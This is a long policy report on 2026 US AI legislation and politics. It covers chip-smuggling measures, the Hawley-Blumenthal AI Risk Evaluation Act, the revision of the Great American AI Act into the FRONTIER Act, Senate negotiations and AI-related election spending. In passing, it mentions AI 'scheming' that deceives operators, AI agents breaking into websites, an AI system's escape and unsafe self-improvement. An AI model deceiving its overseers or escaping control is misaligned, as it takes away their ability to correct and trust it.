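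- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make such chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the feasibility objection was mostly a bargaining position.

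Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported his support on December 3, the day his committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. "Our national security was jeopardized," Scott said in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

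The scandal probably helped, though the Senate had taken up the measures months earlier. Nvidia also had less to lose than in 2025. It had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although older chips had earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of early December.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

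Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experience with classified work.

The programme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. Expert teams would then attack each model's safeguards at least as hard as the department expects real attackers to. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

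A company that released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the release ban depends only on taking part and supplying material, so a developer that cooperated fully could release the model even after receiving an alarming report. The bill is therefore much milder than the government approval requirement that conservative activists requested in their May 2026 letter to Trump.

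The bill would give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's list of dangers includes concerns of both hawks and AI safety advocates: a foreign adversary turning AI into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it. The list also mentions civil liberties, competition and labour markets, which might attract other allies. The bill has no clause preempting state laws, so defenders of those laws have no reason to oppose it on that ground.

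Hawks could worry about the bill's provision on collecting model weights, because a department that collected the weights of every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no detailed rules for storing weights, so an amendment adding such rules might win support from people who otherwise dislike AI regulation.

It is hard to tell who supports S. 2938 apart from Hawley and Blumenthal, because there appears to be no public list of endorsing organisations. Hawley's interest in the bill probably stems as much from his distrust of technology companies as from concern about China. Senator Marsha Blackburn has borrowed the idea. The contents list of her office's 2026 draft framework includes an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the same name as in S. 2938, and repeats the bill's heading on compulsory participation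 and penalties.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September, after AI agents had broken into public websites. In their letter, reported by Solender, they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Trump pointed to China, writing that President Xi Jinping had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

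A separate group of senators was negotiating a broader bill. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that went further than S. 2938 by giving the government power to stop a model's release. It would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

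Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also failed to advance his AI safety bill. A Republican blocked it, Belmore (2026) reported on October 1 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill to hold companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), this position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A sponsor who wants hawks to support testing would do well to keep liability in a separate bill.

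### Would hawks choose speed over safety?

An ally who mainly fears losing to China may help AI safety advocates restrict Chinese companies, then oppose any rule that slows American ones. A good deal of evidence supports this worry. Banks promoted OVERWATCH as a way to ensure "continued American AI dominance", and the bill would require an official "Victory Strategy" for the AI race. GAIN would have given American developers more computing power, which could have sped up the work that AI safety advocates want done more carefully.

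Supporters of the alliance can reply that testing and security serve both aims. A thief who copies an American model gains its abilities without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. Regardless of one's views on superintelligence, a test that reveals how a model could help attack a power grid is useful to the Pentagon.

Chip controls might also give America more time for safety work. FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI policy, that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as those of China's Huawei and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. He also calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If he is right, America could take a few weeks to test each model and still keep most of its lead.

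The reply is convincing for security measures and for tests like those in S. 2938, which would rarely delay a release for long. It is much weaker for a pause or a power to block models, because a hawk may want to use the American lead rather than give up some of it for caution. Hawks have not yet shown that they agree even on testing. Banks's bill on sharing information about threats is encouraging, but neither he nor the other original sponsors of GAIN and OVERWATCH cosponsored S. 2938 when Hawley introduced it.

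Congress can also meet the hawks' main demand, the chip measures, without regulating any American model. If those measures become law in the defence bill, hawks will need AI safety groups less. The groups may then have to ask hawks for help with testing after they have already helped the hawks on chips.

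## How did objections to the Great American AI Act change the bill?

Objections led the sponsors to greatly narrow the act's preemption clause, although they also made it permanent. The sponsors added emergency powers and faster incident reporting, but no group can clearly take credit for those changes. They also dropped whistleblower protection, which at least one friendly critic had asked them to strengthen.

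### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Much of it had little to do with frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it included text from several older bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, fraud and AI education.

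The main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists much the same disclosure duties as the state laws impose.

The draft also built on the outside audits in the Illinois law, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. Each large developer would have had to hire a private auditor, called an "independent verification organization", to check whether the company followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. A Commerce Department centre would have licensed the auditors, with up to $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029.

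Some sections looked like offers to possible allies. Employers announcing mass layoffs would have had to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses, which resembles a demand unions won in California that September. The bill also offered conservatives a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech. In exchange, states would have had to accept the three-year preemption clause. The summary lists nothing on children's chatbots or copyright.

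### Who objected, and why

More than 200 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the preemption clause on June 16. Two days later, over 130 organisations asked congressional leaders to reject the whole bill. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the Young People's Alliance among the signers. The groups argued that only states were protecting the public from AI, and that state legislators had deliberately kept their laws "harmonized, not conflicting".

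The draft expressly spared general laws, lawsuits under the common law, and laws on how people use AI, so Demand Progress exaggerated when it called the draft a ban on state regulation of AI. But laws on using a model are hard to separate from laws on developing it. Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by its effect, whatever its wording, and cited a Supreme Court case about pork. Federal law barred California from regulating slaughterhouses, so the state banned the sale of certain meat. The court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a law on chatbots might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

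The clause therefore threatened laws that mattered to several of the signers. Bullock thought it would almost certainly override some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which concern workers, and AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing training data, which concerns artists. A notice about AI layoffs offered little in exchange and did not win SEIU's support.

AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objected, although the draft contained much of what they wanted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt but had objections too, the Washington Examiner reported. House Democrats' commission on AI complained instead that the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Changing one clause could not satisfy all these critics, since some wanted a smaller bill and others a bigger one.

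### The case for amending the draft

Bullock joked that the draft was a true bipartisan compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it". He thought it would do more harm than good as written, but wanted its critics to help fix it.

Bullock's best argument was that auditors would compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licence of an auditor who approved everything. He also argued that the government should start building this expertise before it needs it, because it cannot do so in a few months.

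The argument depends on the Commerce Department doing the job well. Bullock conceded that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical about AI safety, but thought the legal powers would still be worth having if a later scare changed officials' minds.

Bullock asked for three main changes. First, preemption should be "one-to-one", so that states would lose only their rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports, in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects. Second, whistleblower protection should cover employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Third, the government should have clear power to act when a company ignores its auditor. According to Bullock, Trahan's office signalled that it might agree to the second and third.

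The sponsors heard from both camps at once, so it is hard to say whether proposing amendments or rejecting the bill was the better tactic. The June letters gave the sponsors a reason to retreat on preemption, and proposals like Bullock's offered alternatives they could adopt.

### What changed in July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft. The bill kept only the draft's rules on frontier models, dropping the sections on layoffs, education, cybersecurity and free speech. The sponsors still described a broader framework and could bring those sections back separately. The table compares the official summary of the draft with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

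| Clause | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Earlier demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | No clear source |
| Scope of preemption | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | State lawmakers and many groups objected in June; Bullock proposed this exchange |
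| Length of preemption | Three years | Permanent | No critic asked for this |
| Audits | Licensed auditors check compliance and adequacy at all large developers | Independent auditors check compliance every year; licensed ones assess adequacy at the very largest | Bullock wanted clearer enforcement |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No clear source; New York already requires 72 hours |
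| Emergency powers | None listed | Commerce secretary may suspend a model | Bullock criticised improvised federal action |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation against people who report violations | No protection | Bullock wanted more, not less |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | The same, plus $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Mostly a result of the new emergency powers |

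### Narrower but permanent preemption

The new preemption clause covers the same three subjects that Bullock had listed. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause matches Bullock's list more closely than it matches the June letter, whose signers wanted Congress to reject the bill. But some commentators had read the draft as equally narrow, so the sponsors may only have been clarifying their original intent. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" without naming any, according to Jay Obernolte's office. The opponents together probably forced the change, and Bullock may have influenced its form.

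A state could still pass some strong laws, such as ones that impose liability for a catastrophe or protect whistleblowers, because neither topic is among the three subjects the bill preempts. The bill also exempts laws that protect minors, generally applicable laws, and rules on how state governments use AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that sloppy drafting could extend the clause to safety problems affecting patients and consumers. The text supports this warning, because the part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit these to catastrophes or to frontier models. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic program to report errors that had injured patients, a court could find that the federal act displaced that law, even though the developer would be far too small to have a federal duty to report.

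The group also objected that preemption would start immediately and never end, while the federal system would take years to build. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its rules on safety frameworks that day, but companies would have until March 2028 to publish the frameworks required by the federal law. The largest companies would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the government licensed the first one. If that happened in December 2027, they would have until December 2028. A federal duty to publish a report with each new model would apply sooner and fill part of the gap.

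It is unclear why the three-year limit disappeared. Obernolte had long wanted preemption, and he may have accepted a narrower clause in exchange for making it permanent. A permanent clause hurts states more than a temporary one would if Congress later neglects the federal rules.

### Audits with more steps and fewer companies

Under the draft, licensed auditors would have judged the safety frameworks of all large developers. The FRONTIER Act limits that review to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller developer would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework, although that framework would have to meet minimum federal requirements.

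Adding spending to the test also extends the bill to some additional companies. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion of its investors' money and earned $60 million would have escaped the draft's main duties, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

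The bill partly met Bullock's request for enforcement. A licensed auditor would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any failings. The auditor would then have a week to judge whether that plan was enough, and the government would see the auditor's opinion. The company could be fined for not responding, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow the auditor's recommendations.

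Under the standard, a company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that this leaves the first decision about releasing a risky model to a company that wants to sell it. A developer might argue, for example, that likely medical discoveries justify a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. The licensed auditor could disagree, but by then the model might already be on sale.

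### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, without warning if necessary, lasting up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger remained. Before a final order, the company could go to court only with a constitutional claim.

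The events of June are the most likely reason for this section. Bullock complained that Anthropic had received no due process when the administration made it withdraw a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers as well as the public. But an official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason for the restriction, such as foreign competition.

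In July, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape. The escape happened too late to explain most of the bill's text, but it helped the sponsors defend the text.

### The missing whistleblower section

The draft would have entitled employees and contractors to reinstatement and double back pay if a company punished them for reporting a violation of federal AI law. Bullock thought this added little, because California and other states already protect people who report violations. The sponsors removed the section instead of extending it.

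They did not publicly explain why they left out whistleblower protection. They may have kept only the parts of the draft that belonged to the committees handling commerce and science, and left employment law for another bill. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a serious incident to the government confidentially, but it would not protect an employee whose employer found out. The omission is odd because whistleblower protection is one of the few clauses that could attract both unions and AI safety groups.

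### How the coalition divided

Within a week, Trahan's office published a list of people and groups who had praised the bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The list also includes Encode AI, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, the advocacy group Secure AI Now, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Two organisations that promote independent checks on AI, Fathom and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), especially liked the audits.

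Sponsors choose such lists to make a bill look popular, so this one doesn't show how opinion was divided. It includes no unions, parents' organisations or artists' groups. The praise that came with reservations is more informative. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that "some important issues remain", and AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same point in one of its main objections, but also thanked the sponsors for fixing some problems.

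AI safety groups disagreed more about how to treat the bill's sponsors than about its text. Encode AI and AVERI rewarded the sponsors for a large concession, hoping for another. Americans for Responsible Innovation kept pressing them by calling the remaining problems critical. Neither approach had led to another public version of the bill by early autumn.

In its statement, the Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill's reporting rules, emergency powers and oversight. It did not mention preemption, even though it has a slogan about it. Public Knowledge also endorsed the new bill.

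The positions of the groups behind the June letter are harder to trace. Public Citizen, Common Cause and Demand Progress Action signed the September letter to Senate leaders, which asked for federal law to be a floor. The FRONTIER Act does not meet that demand on the three subjects it covers, so these groups had evidently not accepted its approach to state law. But they were now asking for a federal system instead of just opposing one, and Encode AI and Public Knowledge also signed. SEIU did not sign, but neither did any other union, so its absence is weak evidence of its view of the FRONTIER Act.

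### The Senate talks

The FRONTIER Act had little time to advance. On July 21, Duball counted 33 days left in the year on which both chambers planned to work. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

By then Ted Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating a bill in the Senate. Sources told Gold it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not published a draft, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on it.

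Unlike the House bill, the senators' draft included a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty. The senators' draft kept the House bill's basic bargain over state laws but included a heavier federal duty in exchange.

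Some Democrats wanted much more regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, voiced her concerns about the talks on September 9, Gold reported. When the talks stalled later that month, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January.

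Cantwell published her own plan on October 7. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles rather than a bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the main ideas:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones.
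- The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and auditors would check that companies met the standards.
- Companies would have to report incidents, including AI systems that improved themselves unsafely.
- The plan would also address children's use of AI, worker training and the use of AI in important decisions about people.

The biggest difference between Cantwell's plan and the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors, is government testing. An aide to the committee's Democrats suggested that national-security experts test whether a model could help design weapons, while outside groups test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The plan also covers more of what Cantwell's possible allies want. Her position had hardened considerably since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill on voluntary testing standards.

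Roll Call reported that Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations. That made a deal fragile, because she was the Democrat best placed to persuade her colleagues on the committee and she had no stake in it. Cruz wanted "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that dealt with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

By early December neither the House bill nor a Senate version had become law.

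### What the new majorities change

Bills expire when a Congress ends, so if the FRONTIER Act does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan would then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Cantwell is likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which gives Cruz a good reason to finish a bill during the lame duck and Cantwell a good reason to wait.

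Democrats will also decide which bills reach the floor of each chamber. Until now, Republican committee chairs and leaders have considered AI safety bills only if they included preemption. From January, Democrats could pass one through the House without it, but they would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so preemption will probably remain part of any deal that becomes law. Democrats will have less reason to accept a broad version, though. The June draft's clause looks unachievable, and opponents of preemption may now press for an end date or a delay in the narrower clause.

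House Democrats might create a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena companies. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were leading the effort and that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was open to it. The committee's hearings could expose how companies handle dangerous models. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI would be the most likely to resist, because they might not want to share that role. Rivalry between committees could also slow any bill that needs approval from several of them.

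Meanwhile, states have kept legislating on subjects that the FRONTIER Act would take over. LaCasse describes two laws that Newsom signed before the election. SB 813 has California designate its own independent verification organisations to assess frontier models by 2028, and the other law creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029. Developers could soon face separate audit systems in California and Illinois, which makes their complaint about conflicting rules more convincing than it was in June and gives them more reason to accept federal audits. The new laws also give California's large congressional delegation more state legislation to defend.

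## Does money from AI companies and donors help or harm a coalition?

Money pays for a coalition's lobbyists, polls and election advertising, but it also lets opponents say that someone bought its support. In the 2026 elections, groups that wanted stronger AI rules outspent the industry's main network and had better results. Democrats were winning almost everywhere in November, so neither side's money clearly decided a race for Congress.

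### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, the industry's main network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Gage lists gifts of $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network runs two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

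Public First began a few months later to counter it and also has an arm for each party. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported the first $20 million in February 2026 and noted that federal contractors may not give directly to super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. That condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover the nonprofit's other costs and free other donors' gifts for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in one quarter.

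Two newer groups belong to the faction Gage calls AI Populists. Guardrails Alliance draws on technology workers and two unions of teachers and professors, and had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together, which a former Kamala Harris campaign official helps to lead, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). These groups mostly campaign against Republicans, while Public First seeks allies in both parties.

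### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI political spending range from under $50 million to over $180 million. The lower totals mostly cover what groups spent on election races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) instead counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) also includes money from the cryptocurrency industry, which supplied most of the combined total.

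| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| White, November 3 | $250 million | Election spending by crypto groups ($170.5 million) and AI groups ($79 million) |
| Gage, November 6 | $72.3 million | Election spending by AI super PACs: $27.9 million from the industry side, $44.4 million from safety and populist groups |
| Curi, October 14 | $48 million | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors |
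| Campaign Legal Center, September 29 | Over $180 million | Gifts to super PACs and to nonprofits that need not name their donors |

Adding these figures together would count some money several times. If an investor gives Leading the Future $5 million, which it passes to Think Big for ads, the same $5 million appears as a gift, as a super PAC's income and as election spending. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, warns that such figures "aren't additive". Trackers also disagree about which groups to include and when to stop counting. Even in the South Carolina Senate race alone, estimates of AI money supporting the Republican Darline Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

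Public First reportedly had 10 wins in 17 races. The $63 million reported for it is more than Gage's figure for all the safety and populist groups combined, presumably because it includes money that Gage's source leaves out, such as spending on state races or issue advertising.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Both networks spent most heavily on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

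Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the winner did not oppose regulation either. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) points out that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

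Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. The attacks surely made Bores better known, but so did $15 million of friendly advertising. Bores's own funding was also open to criticism, since Transformer reported in February that three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates.

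### What happened in November

Gage's results, as of November 6, look like a rout of the industry:

| Network | Races | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For three Republicans in close races | All lost |
| Public First | For four Democrats | All won |
| Public First | For five Republicans | Four lost; Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Tomorrow Together | Against six Republicans | All six lost |
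| Guardrails Alliance | Against four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

One of Public First's winning Democrats was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now join the House.

Party explains the election results better than AI policy does. The Democrats backed by Public First's network won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won with Leading the Future's backing against a Republican backed by Public First. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that mostly attacked Republicans was very likely to have a good record.

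The Ohio race casts doubt on the populists' claims. Husted lost even though crypto groups had spent $64 million to help him, so Tomorrow Together's few million probably did not decide the race. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is more interesting because a Democratic wave cannot explain it, but it is only one race.

*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. More people named other factors, including corruption and the cost of living, and voters who care about AI can still vote for their usual party. The local ballot measures on data centres, where the industry lost 40 of 41, are better evidence because voters decided them separately from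 any candidate. But those measures were about buildings, so the results provide little evidence of support for audits of frontier models.

Win rates can mislead even in an ordinary year, because super PACs often give to candidates who are certain to win, partly to earn their gratitude and partly to improve the group's record. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries. The crypto network Fairshake won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

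Money may matter more by frightening legislators than by swaying voters. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he stepped in because a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group could frighten politicians into silence. On that view, Public First is useful if legislators who vote for an audit bill expect its help when the industry attacks them. The populists' approach might make legislators afraid to side with the industry, but it could also make AI safety a Democratic cause. Whatever its motives, Leading the Future made a fair point when it replied to its critics that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate.

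Leading the Future also lost support among its own donors. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted. An adviser to Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving at all. Hashim and Irwin think the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan spending.

### Did safety donors manufacture conservative support?

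Some conservatives claim that left-leaning donors invented the right's interest in AI safety. *The AI Safety Racket*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, describes a network that recruits Republican legislators, talks about children and hides its funding. It traces the network to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. The movement's largest donor on AI is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

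Encode AI gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign in January 2026, days before he introduced Utah's HB 286, according to public records reported by the Washington Examiner that April. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in under three months, through the same law firm, and promoted similar bills there and in Tennessee. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, but its chief executive spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

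Other links are weaker. The Dossier reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, the conservative campaign group, and that the center had received over $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It does not trace any of that money to Humans First. It also treats the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt as part of the network, partly because he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2017, which is weak evidence that anyone paid him to support HB 286.

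A grant alone does not show that a funder controls a group. A funder controls a group if it chooses the group's leaders, dictates its positions or can make it drop a demand. An independent group usually had its own views before it was funded and will sometimes disagree with its donors. Suppose a foundation pays a parents' association to hire a lobbyist. If the parents already wanted limits on chatbots, the money helped them make their case, but it would be fair to say the foundation controls the association if it wrote the demands and then found parents to make them.

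Safety groups promoted much the same bill in state after state. Many advocacy groups do this, but it means HB 286 was not a purely local idea. The donation to Fiefia is weaker evidence that they bought his support, because he kept defending HB 286 after the White House condemned it. Neither article traces a grant from safety donors to the child-safety groups that supported the bill, and bereaved parents had their own reasons to believe that chatbots could be dangerous.

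Humans First looks more like a manufactured organisation, if The Dossier is right about who set it up. But its conservative supporters' beliefs seem sincere, since Steve Bannon kept to his position in September even when it meant contradicting Trump.

The accused groups deny any partisan purpose. Adam Billen of Encode told the Washington Examiner that his group was a nonpartisan nonprofit working with policymakers "across both parties". The Secure AI Project said it supported legislators of both parties, and that much of the interest from officials probably came from the public's wish for guardrails. The project's case would be more convincing if it named its donors.

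### The same test for the industry

Leading the Future fails the test for independence more clearly than Encode does. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman, a major donor to the group, helped found it, as did OpenAI's Chris Lehane. The group also started Build American AI, a nonprofit that advertises for federal rules in place of state ones (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025)). Viewers could easily mistake the nonprofit for a citizens' campaign.

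The network's election advertisements often hid its interest in AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's two arms paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that an advertisement for Gober never explicitly mentioned AI and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China".

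The industry network is more open than some safety groups in one respect. Super PACs must report their donors, so anyone can look up who funded Think Big. Public First Action and Build American AI are nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Campaign Legal Center, which wants less corporate money in elections, criticises Anthropic's giving along with OpenAI's.

### Is the Alliance for a Better Future an industry ally?

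Little evidence supports Gage's listing of the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of Leading the Future. When the Alliance launched in March, Mitchell named Leading the Future as an example of what the Alliance hoped to counter. The Alliance also praised the FRONTIER Act in July.

Gage's account of the Alliance's spending relies partly on *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White found that the Alliance spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost, but reported no link to Leading the Future. The best evidence for Gage's description is a Kansas advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". However, a conservative group could oppose their kind of regulation and still want its own, and Public First also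 backed Republicans.

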